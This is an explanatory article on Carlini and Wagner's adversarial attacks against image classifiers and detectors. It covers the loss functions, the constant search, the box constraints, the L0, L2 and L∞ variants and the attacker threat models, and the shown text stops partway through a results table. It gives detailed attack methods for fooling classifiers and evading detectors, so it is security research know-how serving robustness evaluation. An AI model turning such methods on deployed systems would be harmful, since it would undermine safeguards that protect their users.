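# Carlini and Wagner's attacks on neural network classifiers and adversarial-example detectors

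## What did Carlini and Wagner set out to test?

The Carlini and Wagner attacks change an image so slightly that a person hardly notices, but a neural network gives it a wrong label chosen by the attacker. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published them in 2016 at the University of California, Berkeley, where Carlini was Wagner's doctoral student. Wagner was already well known for breaking ciphers and wireless security protocols, and he and Carlini similarly wanted to find out whether published defences for neural networks held. Several research groups had reported that existing attacks failed against their defences, but it was unclear whether the networks had become safe or the attacks were too weak.

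### Classifiers and their scores

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed number of classes. A neural network does this in layers. Each layer typically multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants and applies a non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The network computes a score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, which gives positive numbers that add up to one. People usually read these numbers as probabilities, and the classifier's label is the class with the largest.

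Suppose a network has three classes, cat, dog and ship, and a picture gets the logits 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which sum to 11.11, so the softmax outputs are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the label is "cat". If all three logits are multiplied by ten, the label stays the same, but the output for "cat" rises to 0.99995, and moderate changes in the logits hardly move it. An attacker who relies on the slope of the probabilities then has almost nothing to follow, although the logits still change with every pixel.

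### What counts as a small change

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. The term dates from 2013, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still defines it by a small, well-crafted change to a real input. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack is harder because it must produce a particular one. Turning the cat above into a "ship", for example, requires raising the lowest of the three scores above the other two. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner considered only targeted attacks.

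"Slightly" needs a number. Researchers scale pixel values from 0 to 1 and mostly use one of three distances between the original and the altered image:

- L0 counts the pixels that differ.
- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance: square the change in each pixel, add up the squares, take the root.
- L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel.

Changing an image of four grey pixels from (0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.0) to (0.2, 0.8, 0.5, 0.0) alters the pixels by 0, 0.3, −0.4 and 0, so L0 is 2, L2 is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5, and L∞ is 0.4. If every pixel in a 784-pixel image changes by 0.02, L0 is 784 and L∞ is only 0.02, while L2 is 0.56, close to its value for the four-pixel image. Which change is smaller therefore depends on the distance used. Carlini and Wagner declined to say which distance best matches human sight. They built one attack for each because earlier attacks and defences had relied on all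 three.

Carlini and Wagner used three standard image datasets in their experiments. MNIST contains 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images of ten kinds of object, each 32 by 32 pixels, and is much harder to classify. ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 classes. For this dataset they used a pre-trained network, Inception v3, which takes images of 299 by 299 pixels and ranks the correct class among its top five predictions 96% of the time.

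### Gradient descent on the input

Training a network means adjusting its weights. The trainer picks a loss function, a number that is large when the output is wrong, and computes its gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the weights change. A small step the opposite way lowers the loss, and training repeats that step many thousands of times. An attacker can use the same machinery with the roles exchanged. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, describe the trick plainly: the gradients update the input instead of the network's parameters. For a target label *t* the attacker chooses a loss that is small when the network outputs *t*, holds the weights fixed, and repeats

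$$x \leftarrow x - \alpha \, \nabla_x \, \text{loss}(x, t),$$

where α is the step size.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a simple account of how invisible changes to pixels can add up to a different label. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of *n* pixels, with weights of average magnitude *m*. If the attacker moves every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by ε*mn*. With 784 pixels, *m* = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, it grows by 3.9, enough to move "ship" from last place to first in the example above if the other two scores stayed the same. With more pixels, the attacker can get the same growth from a smaller change to each one. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out.

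Adversarial examples made for one model often fool another, which is called transferability. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained networks of the same design on each. Altered images that only just fooled one network fooled the other 5.9% of the time. When the researchers enlarged the same changes to a typical size of 0.1 per pixel, the figure rose to 43%, against 2.7% for random noise of that size. An attacker can therefore make transfer much more likely by accepting somewhat larger changes, though it is not guaranteed.

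### The attacks already in use

Two groups independently developed gradient attacks on neural networks. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), which first appeared in 2013 and went online later, used gradient descent to get malicious PDF files past classifiers. The attacker could only add keywords to a file, because removing content tends to break it.

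Szegedy and colleagues worked on images and coined the name "adversarial example". They looked for the smallest change that would make a network give an image a chosen label. To do this, they used the L-BFGS optimiser to minimise a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for that label, and searched over the weighting. With changes averaging 0.0065 per pixel, they made AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, label a range of photographs "ostrich". On MNIST, random noise so heavy that the digits were barely readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while adversarial changes about a sixteenth that size left none.

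L-BFGS was slow, and the next attacks made different trade-offs between precision and speed. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues computes a single gradient and moves every pixel by the same amount ε, up or down according to the gradient's sign. With ε = 0.25, it made one MNIST network misclassify 89.4% of the images. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) replaced the one large step with many small ones, starting from the original image and clipping every pixel back to within ε of its original value after each step. Many of the resulting images still fooled the classifier after the researchers printed them and photographed the prints with a phone.

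Both methods measure change by L∞. Papernot and colleagues' attack, JSMA, aims to keep L0 small instead. It uses derivatives to rank pixels by how much they raise the target class and lower the others, then alters the most useful ones a few at a time. On MNIST, it got images classified as the chosen digit 97% of the time while changing about 4% of the pixels. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) describes an untargeted attack that keeps L2 small. The attack treats the network as linear near the current image, so flat surfaces separate the classes and the distance to the nearest one has an exact formula. It moves the image to that surface, recomputes the surfaces, and repeats until the label changes.

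Much later testing uses projected gradient descent, in the form that *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made standard. It runs the iterative method many times, each time from a random point within the permitted distance. When Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 starting points around a single image, the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as a sign that other attacks relying on gradients alone would not do much better, but they did not rule out rare, isolated points with much higher loss.

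### What a failed attack is worth

For a given image, let *d*\* be the distance to the nearest adversarial example. This is the true robustness of the network at that image, and nobody can read it off directly. If an attacker finds an adversarial example at distance *d*, then *d*\* is at most *d*: a successful attack puts an upper bound on robustness. If someone proves that no adversarial example exists within a radius *r*, then *d*\* is at least *r*, a lower bound. Together,

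$$r \le d^* \le d.$$

A failed attack supplies neither number. The nearest adversarial example may lie just where the search did not go.

Biggio and colleagues had run into this in their first experiments. Adding five to ten keywords got a malicious PDF past a linear classifier almost every time, while neural networks seemed much more robust. The networks' output was nearly flat over large regions, so the descent stopped after a few steps. When the researchers added a term that pulled each file towards known legitimate ones, the descent left these regions and evasion of the same classifiers rose sharply.

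The choice of attack can also distort a measurement of robustness when every attack succeeds. For one MNIST network, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated the average L2 size of the change needed to make the network misclassify an image, as a fraction of the image's own L2 size. DeepFool gave 0.20, L-BFGS 0.25 and the fast gradient sign method 1.0. The network therefore looks five times as robust when measured with the fast gradient sign method as it does with DeepFool. Part of the gap arises because the changes were measured in L2, while the fast gradient sign method is designed for L∞, but a reader who saw only the 1.0 figure could not know that.

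Szegedy and colleagues had suggested a simple way to prove a lower bound on the size of the change needed to alter a label. It involves bounding how far each layer can stretch the difference between two inputs, then multiplying the bounds. If the product is small enough, no small change can alter the label. But their bounds for the eight main layers of AlexNet multiply to roughly 790,000, so the radius within which they guarantee the label is close to zero.

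Exact answers do exist for small networks. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017), Carlini, Katz and colleagues used a verification program called Reluplex, which either finds an adversarial example within a given radius or proves that there is none. Shrinking the radius until Reluplex proves that none exists closes the gap between *r* and *d*. They used this method to prove that retraining a network on adversarial examples had raised the necessary distortion by a factor of 4.2, so it can support a defence as well as refute one. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes the method as slow and unable to scale to large networks.

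Attacks were the only way to test the networks people wanted to defend, and a weak attack gives a loose upper bound on a network's robustness. Carlini and Wagner therefore set out to build stronger attacks and rerun the tests that defences had passed. They first tested defensive distillation, a retraining method whose inventors reported that it cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. They then tested ten detectors, which are meant to recognise adversarial examples and reject them.

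### What the attacker knows

A defence may stop attackers who don't know how it works but fail against those who do. Carlini and Wagner therefore tested distillation under a white-box assumption, which gives the attacker complete access to the network, including its design and all its weights. They considered this realistic as well as cautious, since an attacker who can only query a network can train a substitute, attack that, and rely on transferability, the tendency of inputs that fool one network to fool another.

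Detectors add a second thing to know about, and Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, separated three levels of knowledge:

- A zero-knowledge attacker does not know that there is a detector. The tester makes adversarial examples against the bare classifier with a strong attack and checks whether the detector flags them.
- A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the classifier and the detector completely. The tester writes a new loss function that is small only when the image both gets the wrong label and passes as ordinary.
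- A limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector is in use and how its owner trained it, but has neither its parameters nor the exact training data. The tester trains a substitute on separate data of similar size and quality, attacks the substitute with full knowledge, and tries the results on the original.

Carlini and Wagner credit this scheme to Biggio and colleagues, whose paper includes only the perfect-knowledge and limited-knowledge levels. A detector that misses the zero-knowledge attack has failed at every level, because a better-informed attacker can use the same images. If the perfect-knowledge attack fails, the limited-knowledge attack will fail too. The limited-knowledge test is therefore worth running only on a detector that catches the zero-knowledge attack but misses the perfect-knowledge one.

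### The papers, 2016 to 2018

- July 2016: *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, a short paper in which a slightly modified existing attack reaches the chosen label on 96.4% of MNIST images.
- August 2016: *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, with the three new attacks. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy published it in 2017 and gave it the best student paper award.
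- May 2017: *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, on the ten detectors, presented that November at the AISec workshop in Dallas.
- November 2017: *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, on three further defences.
- January 2018: *Audio Adversarial Examples*, which carries targeted attacks over to speech recognition.
- February 2018: *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, written with Anish Athalye, which circumvents seven of nine defences accepted at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations.

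## How do their three attacks work?

All three attacks try to solve the problem that Szegedy and colleagues posed in 2013, which is to find the smallest change to an image that makes a classifier give it a chosen label. The other two attacks are based on the L2 attack. The L0 attack runs it repeatedly on fewer and fewer pixels, and the L∞ attack uses the same method with a different term for measuring distance.

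### From a constraint to a loss

Write *x* for the original image, δ for the change, *t* for the target label and *C*(*x*) for the label that the network gives. *F*(*x*)ᵢ is the softmax output for class *i*, and *Z*(*x*)ᵢ is its logit. With *D* for whichever distance the attacker cares about, the problem is

$$\text{minimise } D(x, x+\delta) \quad \text{such that } C(x+\delta) = t \ \text{ and } \ x+\delta \in [0,1]^n.$$

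The last condition keeps every pixel between black and white. The difficult one is *C*(*x* + δ) = *t*. A label stays the same across a whole region of images and then flips, so it has no slope for gradient descent to follow. Carlini and Wagner replace it with a function *f* that does have a slope, and that is zero or less exactly when the network outputs *t*. They then add *f* to the distance:

$$\text{minimise } D(x, x+\delta) + c \cdot f(x+\delta) \quad \text{such that } x+\delta \in [0,1]^n.$$

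The constant *c* sets how much distance the attacker will accept in return for a given drop in *f*. Carlini and Wagner note that for some value of *c*, the best solution to the new problem is also the best solution to the old one. Gradient descent may not find that solution, and how close it gets depends heavily on *f*.

Szegedy and colleagues had already traded distance against a loss in this way, using cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which equals −log *F*(*x*)ₜ. Carlini and Wagner kept this trade-off but chose the loss by experiment. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of the field, describes the empirically chosen loss as the core of their method.

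### Seven candidate losses

Carlini and Wagner tried seven functions. In the formulas below, *a*⁺ means *a* if it is positive and zero otherwise, and softplus(*a*) = log(1 + *e*ᵃ) is a smooth version of the same thing. They print the seven as follows:

$$
\begin{aligned}
f_1(x') &= -\text{loss}_{F,t}(x') + 1 \\
f_2(x') &= \left(\max_{i \neq t} F(x')_i - F(x')_t\right)^+ \\
f_3(x') &= \text{softplus}\left(\max_{i \neq t} F(x')_i - F(x')_t\right) - \log 2 \\
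f_4(x') &= \left(0.5 - F(x')_t\right)^+ \\
f_5(x') &= -\log\left(2F(x')_t - 2\right) \\
f_6(x') &= \left(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t\right)^+ \\
f_7(x') &= \text{softplus}\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t\right) - \log 2
\end{aligned}
$$

The functions *f*₂ and *f*₆ measure how far the target trails the leading class, *f*₂ in probabilities and *f*₆ in logits. *f*₃ and *f*₇ are their respective smooth versions. *f*₄ requires the target's probability to reach one half, which is slightly too strict when there are more than two classes, since a class can then have the highest probability with 40%.

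Two of the formulas cannot be right as printed. Because the cross-entropy loss is −log *F*ₜ, *f*₁ equals 1 + log *F*ₜ, which gets smaller as the target becomes less likely. Minimising it would drive the image away from the target. In *f*₅ the quantity 2*F*ₜ − 2 is never positive, so its logarithm does not exist. The evident corrections are to reverse the sign in *f*₁ and to drop the "− 2" in *f*₅:

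$$f_1(x') = \text{loss}_{F,t}(x') - \log 2, \qquad f_5(x') = -\log\left(2F(x')_t\right).$$

Each is then zero or less once the target's probability reaches one half. The constant in *f*₁ also has to change from 1 to log 2, because with 1 the function would already reach zero at a probability of 0.37, when another class may still be more probable.

The errors probably date from a rewrite. An earlier draft of the paper compared the losses on untargeted attacks, using the probability of the correct class, *F*ₛ. It gave the two formulas with the correct signs, as −loss + 1 and −log(2 − 2*F*ₛ). Carlini's doctoral dissertation, *Evaluation and Design of Robust Neural Network Defenses* (2018), which grew out of this work, reprints the faulty versions.

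The corrected *f*₁ and *f*₅ are the same function, yet they gave different results in the experiment, so the code must have treated them differently in some way that the formulas do not show. Cutting *f*₅ off at zero but not *f*₁ could explain the difference.

### Which loss works best

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness* (2016) reports the comparison on 1,000 random MNIST images. Carlini and Wagner combined each loss with each of three ways of keeping pixels in range. For each combination, they tried 20 values of *c* and ran 10,000 steps of gradient descent for each value, a total of 200,000 steps per image and target. The table gives the average L2 distance and the success rate when the target is a random wrong digit. It covers two of the three ways, which are explained later in this section.

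| Loss | Computed from | Change of variables | Clipping after each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| *f*₁ | log-probability | 4.35 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) |
| *f*₂ | probabilities | 3.22 (44%) | 15.06 (74%) |
| *f*₃ | probabilities | 3.47 (44%) | 15.84 (74%) |
| *f*₄ | probability | 4.03 (55%) | 7.60 (71%) |
| *f*₅ | log-probability | 3.58 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) |
| *f*₆ | logits | 3.47 (100%) | 3.41 (100%) |
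| *f*₇ | logits | 3.53 (100%) | 3.43 (100%) |

The averages cover only successful attacks, so the 3.22 for *f*₂ does not make it the best loss, because it reached the target on fewer than half the images, presumably the easier ones. Against the hardest of the nine wrong digits, and with the change of variables, *f*₂, *f*₃ and *f*₄ succeeded on 18%, 17% and 24% of images, while the other four losses succeeded on every image.

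Carlini and Wagner chose *f*₆, though it does only a few per cent better than *f*₅ and *f*₇. Losses built on raw probabilities do much worse in the table than all the rest, and taking a logarithm is enough to move a loss into the better group. In the later comparison, cross-entropy always succeeds and three other losses do much worse, but the paper calls cross-entropy the worst of the seven. That was true in the earlier draft, where untargeted attacks with the change of variables averaged a distance of 2.03 with cross-entropy and 1.11 with *f*₆.

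### An image with two pixels

A small example shows what *c* does. An image has two pixels, *x*₁ = 0.6 and *x*₂ = 0.4, and a network has two classes with logits 4*x*₁ and 4*x*₂. The logits are 2.4 and 1.6, so the network labels the image class 1. The attacker wants class 2, whose logit is 0.8 lower.

The cheapest way to close the gap is to darken the first pixel and brighten the second by the same amount *a*. The gap shrinks to 0.8 − 8*a*. The L2 attack uses the square of the distance, here 2*a*², because it has a simpler gradient and the same minimum. The attacker therefore minimises

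$$2a^2 + c \cdot (0.8 - 8a)^+.$$

While class 1 has the higher logit, the derivative is 4*a* − 8*c*, so gradient descent settles at *a* = 2*c*. With *c* = 0.02, *a* is 0.04 and the image is (0.56, 0.44), which is still labeled class 1. With *c* = 0.05, *a* reaches 0.1, where both pixels are 0.5 and the logits tie. The change is then (−0.1, +0.1), an L2 distance of √0.02 ≈ 0.141. Increasing *a* slightly more changes the label to class 2.

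A larger *c* does not change this answer. Past the tie, the loss stays at zero, so only the distance term has a slope, and it points back towards the original. The cut-off in *f*₆ is there so that moving further away after the label has changed does not reduce the loss.

The same calculation works for any linear gap. If the target trails by *m* and the gradient of the gap has length *g*, the smallest change has length *m*/*g*, and the attack reaches it once *c* is at least 2*m*/*g*². Here *m* is 0.8 and *g*² is 32, so the smallest change again has length 0.141 and *c* must be at least 0.05.

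### Why probabilities mislead the search

Multiplying both logits by ten, to 40*x*₁ and 40*x*₂, changes no labels, and the nearest adversarial example is still (0.5, 0.5). The gap between the logits starts at 8 and falls steadily by 80 per unit of *a*, so *f*₆ succeeds with *c* = 0.005. At that value, the push from the loss and the pull from the distance balance exactly where the two logits are equal.

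The probability of class 2, by contrast, starts at 0.0003 and rises at a rate of only 0.027 per unit of *a*. At the tie it rises at a rate of 20, about 750 times as fast. An attacker who uses *f*₄ needs a *c* of at least 0.69 for gradient descent to leave the nearly flat region around the original image. With that same *c*, the gradient of the loss term at the tie is 34 times as large as the gradient of the distance term.

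If *c* is large, gradient descent follows the direction that lowers the loss fastest and almost ignores the distance. With two pixels this isn't a problem, because that direction also requires the smallest change. A real network is nonlinear, so the direction that is steepest at the start may lead to a distant adversarial example even when a closer one exists.

The contrast is far more extreme in real networks. Carlini and Wagner measured an average slope of about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example, which is roughly half a million times steeper. When they searched for *c* between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10¹⁰ using *f*₄, the average value selected was a million.

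Logits are much steadier than probabilities. Carlini and Wagner made adversarial examples for the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, and followed the target class's logit along the straight line from each original image to its adversarial version. The logit rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. In their later paper on detectors, they wrote that probabilities vary by roughly several orders of magnitude during an attack, while logits usually vary by only one. When they wrote loss functions to attack particular detectors, they likewise chose functions whose size stays fairly steady.

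Carlini and Wagner's derivation compares the distance a small step adds, ε, with the gain, *c* times the slope times ε. It concludes that *c* must exceed one over the slope before the image moves at all. That is correct for plain distance, but the L2 attack squares the distance, so a small step adds only ε² and any positive *c* gets the image moving. With a tiny slope, though, the image stops again almost at once, so *c* still has to be enormous to move it far.

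They apply the argument to cross-entropy as well as to *f*₄, but a very small probability does not flatten the slope of log *F*ₜ, because that slope is the slope of *F*ₜ divided by *F*ₜ itself. This fits the results, in which cross-entropy never failed. It probably produced larger distances for another reason, such as the lack of a cut-off. The loss keeps falling as the classifier becomes more confident in the wrong answer, even after the label has changed.

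### The search for *c*

Unlike in the two-pixel case, the gradient in a deep network changes direction from place to place, and the class that the target must outscore may change along the way. There can also be many local minima, points where every small step makes the result worse although a better solution exists elsewhere. So no formula gives the right *c*. With *f*₆ on MNIST, values below 0.1 rarely produced an adversarial example. Values above 1 always did, but the images were further from the originals.

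Carlini and Wagner use the smallest *c* that works, so that gradient descent reduces the distance and the loss together. In 70% of cases, the resulting distance was within 5% of the smallest that the same attack found for that image with any *c*, and in 98% it was within 30%. The true nearest adversarial example could be even closer.

The program for the L2 attack, *l2_attack.py* (Carlini 2016), finds *c* by binary search. It starts at 0.001 and multiplies by ten until the attack succeeds, then repeatedly tries the midpoint between the largest value that failed and the smallest that worked. On the two-pixel image, the sequence would be 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 0.055, 0.0325, and so on, ending at the ninth value, 0.0508, just above the true threshold of 0.05. Each value gets a run of up to 10,000 steps, and the program keeps the closest successful image from any step of any run.

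Carlini and Wagner compute the steps with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts each variable's step according to the recent size of that variable's gradient. They also tried plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. All three optimisers gave equally good images, but Adam was much faster. In 92% of cases, it came within 5% of its final result in 1,000 steps.

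The attack needs logits, but a user can easily supply softmax probabilities by mistake. In *nn robust attacks*, the instructions for the released code, Carlini (2016) asks for a model without its softmax layer. The program for the L0 attack also stops with an error if the model's outputs all lie between zero and one and add up to one, unless the user overrides the check with a setting whose name begins "I_KNOW_WHAT_I_AM_DOING".

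### Keeping pixels in range

Nothing so far stops gradient descent from making a pixel darker than black. The L-BFGS optimiser of earlier attacks could handle such limits itself, but Adam cannot. Carlini and Wagner compared three remedies:

- *Projected gradient descent* takes an ordinary step and then clips each pixel back to between 0 and 1. The trouble comes with optimisers that remember earlier steps, because clipping moves the image without updating that memory.
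- *Clipped gradient descent* lets the stored values run free and clips them only when it computes the loss. If a value runs up to 1.3, the network sees 1.0, and small changes in the stored value make no difference. The gradient there is zero, so gradient descent cannot tell that a lower value might be better.
- *Change of variables* describes each pixel by a new number *w* that can take any value, and sets

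$$x_i + \delta_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tanh(w_i) + 1\right).$$

The attacker sets each pixel to (tanh(*w*) + 1)/2 and runs Adam on *w*. Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, the pixel always lies between 0 and 1, and the attacker never has to clip it. A pixel of 0.5 corresponds to *w* = 0, and a pixel of 0.6 to *w* = 0.203.

Fully black and fully white pixels correspond to infinite *w*, so the program shrinks the range of pixel values very slightly, and a black pixel starts at about *w* = −7.6. Tanh is nearly flat at such values. A pixel with value *x* moves at a rate of 2*x*(1 − *x*) as *w* changes, which is 0.5 for mid-grey and almost zero for black. Many pixels are affected, because most of an MNIST image is black. Adam largely compensates by enlarging the steps of variables whose gradients are consistently small.

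The final attack uses the change of variables, which did about as well as projected descent and clearly better than clipped descent at finding close images. For *f*₆ and a random target, the average distance was 3.47 with the change of variables, 3.41 with projected descent and 4.11 with clipped descent. The order was the same for the hardest target.

### The confidence margin

An image that only just crosses the boundary may cross back after a slight disturbance, or when someone shows it to a different network. Carlini and Wagner therefore let the attacker demand a margin, κ. The complete L2 attack searches for the *w* that solves

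$$\text{minimise } \left\| \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1) - x \right\|_2^2 + c \cdot f\left(\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1)\right),$$

$$\text{where } f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\ -\kappa\right).$$

With κ = 0, the loss is *f*₆. A larger κ lets the loss keep falling after the label has changed, until the target's logit exceeds every other logit by κ.

If κ is 0.4 in the first version of the two-pixel example, with logits 4*x*₁ and 4*x*₂, the attack must close a gap of 0.8 and open a lead of 0.4, so *a* has to reach 0.15. The smallest change becomes (−0.15, +0.15), the distance rises from 0.141 to 0.212, and *c* must be at least 0.075. If *c* is 0.06, gradient descent stops at *a* = 0.12. The label is already class 2, but Carlini's program counts this as a failure because the lead is only 0.16.

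If the target's logit exceeds every other logit by at least κ, the target's probability is at least *e*^κ times that of any other class. For κ = 0.4 the ratio is 1.49, or about 60% to 40% in a two-class network. The extra distortion needed for a given κ depends on the scale of the logits, so the same κ can be much stricter for one network than for another. Making the logits ten times as large reduces the extra change per pixel needed for a margin of 0.4 from 0.05 to 0.005.

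Carlini and Wagner set κ to zero when they wanted adversarial images as close as possible to the originals, and raised it to make the images transfer from one network to another.

### Restarts and rounding

Gradient descent from the original image may end in a poor local minimum, so Carlini and Wagner run it again from several random points. They draw these points from the ball of radius *r* around the original image, where *r* is the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far, and run a fixed number of steps from each. In the earlier draft, they reported that restarts reduced the distortion by 12% on average. *l2_attack.py* omits the restarts and starts every run from the original image, so the unmodified code is a slightly weaker attack than the one the paper describes.

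The last step is to turn the result into an image file. The attack treats each pixel as a real number between 0 and 1, but an ordinary image stores a whole number from 0 to 255, so Carlini and Wagner multiply by 255 and round to the nearest whole number. Rounding hardly affects an attack such as the fast gradient sign method with ε = 0.1, which moves every pixel by about 25 levels, but it can erase very small changes. Inception v3 takes 268,203 numbers per image, so an L2 change of 0.5 spread evenly over them changes each by about 0.001. That is less than half a level, which is about 0.002, so rounding would undo the change.

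If rounding spoils an adversarial example, the attacker repairs it by changing one pixel value at a time and keeping the changes that help most. The two-pixel image needs this repair. Its original pixels are at levels 153 and 102, and the best solution puts both at 127.5. Rounding up makes both 128, which leaves the classes tied. Lowering the first pixel to 127 breaks the tie in favour of class 2, and the distance grows only from 0.141 to 0.144. Carlini and Wagner say this repair never failed, and the success rates in their paper are all for images after rounding.

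### The L0 attack

The L0 distance has no useful gradient because altering a pixel by 0.001 adds as much to the distance as altering it by 0.9, and a small further change to an altered pixel adds nothing. Carlini and Wagner therefore use their L2 attack in a process of elimination.

1. Allow every pixel to change.
2. Run the L2 attack on the allowed pixels. If it fails, stop and return the last successful image.
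3. Estimate how much each pixel's change contributed to lowering *f*.
4. Set the pixel that contributed least back to its original value, freeze it there for good, and return to step 2.

In step 3, the attacker computes the gradient *g* of *f* at the adversarial image and multiplies each pixel's gradient by its change, *g*ᵢδᵢ. The gradient gives the effect on *f* per unit of change, so the product estimates the effect of the whole change. Carlini and Wagner found that a simpler rule, choosing the pixel with the smallest change regardless of its gradient, left 1.5 times as many altered pixels.

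The paper's rule again has a sign problem. It freezes the pixel with the smallest *g*ᵢδᵢ, but this product is negative for a change that lowers *f*, so the rule taken literally would freeze the most useful pixel. Carlini (2016), in *l0_attack.py*, multiplies the absolute values instead, which gives the intended result.

On the two-pixel image, the L2 attack returns the change (−0.1, +0.1), and both pixels contribute equally. If the attacker freezes the first pixel, the second must rise by 0.2, which makes the image (0.6, 0.6). Freezing the second as well would make the attack impossible, so the process stops with one altered pixel. The L2 distance has grown from 0.141 to 0.2, while the L0 distance has fallen from 2 to 1.

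JSMA, the earlier L0 attack by Papernot and colleagues, grows the set of changed pixels instead of shrinking it. In their earlier draft, Carlini and Wagner argued that shrinking is better because a complete adversarial example shows which pixels contribute little, whereas an attacker who is growing the set has to guess which pixels will matter. Shrinking doesn't guarantee the smallest possible set, because the attacker never unfreezes a pixel and an unlucky early choice can rule out a smaller set. Carlini and Wagner therefore call the result minimal but possibly not minimum.

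Running the L2 attack hundreds of times would be slow, so the L0 attack uses two shortcuts. First, each round starts from the previous round's solution instead of the original image (a warm start), because freezing one more pixel usually changes the solution very little. Second, the program freezes several pixels per round, at most about 0.3 times the square root of the number still altered, or nine when all 784 pixels of an MNIST image have changed. With the warm start, the L0 attack takes about as long as one run of the L2 attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but much longer on ImageNet.

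The choice of *c* is cruder here than in the L2 attack. In the paper, *c* starts at 0.0001 and doubles after every failure, up to a limit of 10¹⁰. In the program, it starts at 0.001 and the search stops at two million. The program also requires the target's logit to exceed the others by at least 0.01, which rules out ties.

### The L∞ attack

For L∞, the obvious approach is to put the largest change to any pixel in place of the L2 term and minimise

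$$c \cdot f(x+\delta) + \|\delta\|_\infty.$$

Carlini and Wagner tried penalizing the largest change to any pixel and got very poor results. Suppose one pixel has changed by 0.50 and another by 0.49. The penalty depends only on the larger change, so its gradient shrinks that change and doesn't affect the other, while the loss pushes both to grow. After one step the changes might be 0.48 and 0.51. The penalty then acts only on the second pixel, and the next step makes the first change the larger one again. The search keeps alternating like this and makes hardly any progress. In an image with thousands of pixels near the maximum, the penalty restrains only one of them at a time.

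The cure is to penalise every pixel whose change exceeds a threshold τ:

$$\text{minimise } c \cdot f(x+\delta) + \sum_i \left(|\delta_i| - \tau\right)^+.$$

The penalty now applies to all the large changes at once and ignores changes below τ. The threshold τ starts at 1, the most any pixel can change, so it has no effect at first. Whenever the attack succeeds with every change below τ, the attacker multiplies τ by 0.9 and runs the attack again from the solution just found. When the attack can no longer keep every change below τ, the attacker uses the last successful image.

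The formula in the paper has δᵢ where the one above has |δᵢ|. Without the absolute value, the penalty would apply only to pixels that become brighter. An attacker could then darken the first pixel of the two-pixel image by 0.2 without penalty, although changing each pixel by 0.1 is enough. *attack_cw.py*, an independent program for the L∞ attack that builds on Carlini's code, takes the absolute value.

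With the absolute value in place, the two-pixel attack succeeds at thresholds of 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on down to 0.109. The search ends at the next threshold, 0.098, because the image needs a change of 0.1. The answer is at most 0.109, which is within 10% of the true minimum. If the largest change is already well below τ, *attack_cw.py* lowers τ to that change before multiplying by 0.9, which would cut the 23 rounds here to two or three. It also stops when τ falls to 1/256, about the size of one level in an 8-bit image.

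Carlini and Wagner choose *c* as in the L0 attack, starting very low and doubling it. A low start matters because the penalty pulls on each pixel with a fixed force of 1. In the two-pixel example, the loss pushes each pixel with a force of 4*c*, so once *c* exceeds 0.25, the loss is stronger than the penalty and pushes the pixels past any threshold until the label changes. With warm starts, the whole sequence takes about as long as a single run of the L2 attack.

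## How did ordinary and distilled networks fare?

Carlini and Wagner ran their attacks first on undefended networks, to compare them with older attacks, and then on networks trained with defensive distillation. For MNIST and CIFAR-10 they trained the same nine-layer networks that the defence's inventors had used, with accuracies of 99.5% and 80%. CIFAR-10 networks with about 95% accuracy existed by then, but using one would have made the comparison with the published defence less exact.

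Carlini and Wagner attacked the first 1,000 test images of each of these datasets, and 1,000 ImageNet photographs that Inception v3 had classified correctly. Some wrong labels are much easier to reach than others, so they reported results for a random target as well as for the easiest and the hardest. They counted an attack as successful if it reached the target label, however much it changed the image, so a success rate means little without the amount of distortion.

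### Undefended networks

All three of Carlini and Wagner's attacks made the network output the target class for every image in every dataset. The table gives the average distortion for a randomly chosen target class, with the success rate in brackets where it was below 100%.

| Distance | Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (pixels) | Carlini and Wagner | 16 | 13 | 410 |
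| L0 (pixels) | JSMA, better version | 45 | 58 | could not run |
| L2 | Carlini and Wagner | 1.76 | 0.33 | 0.96 |
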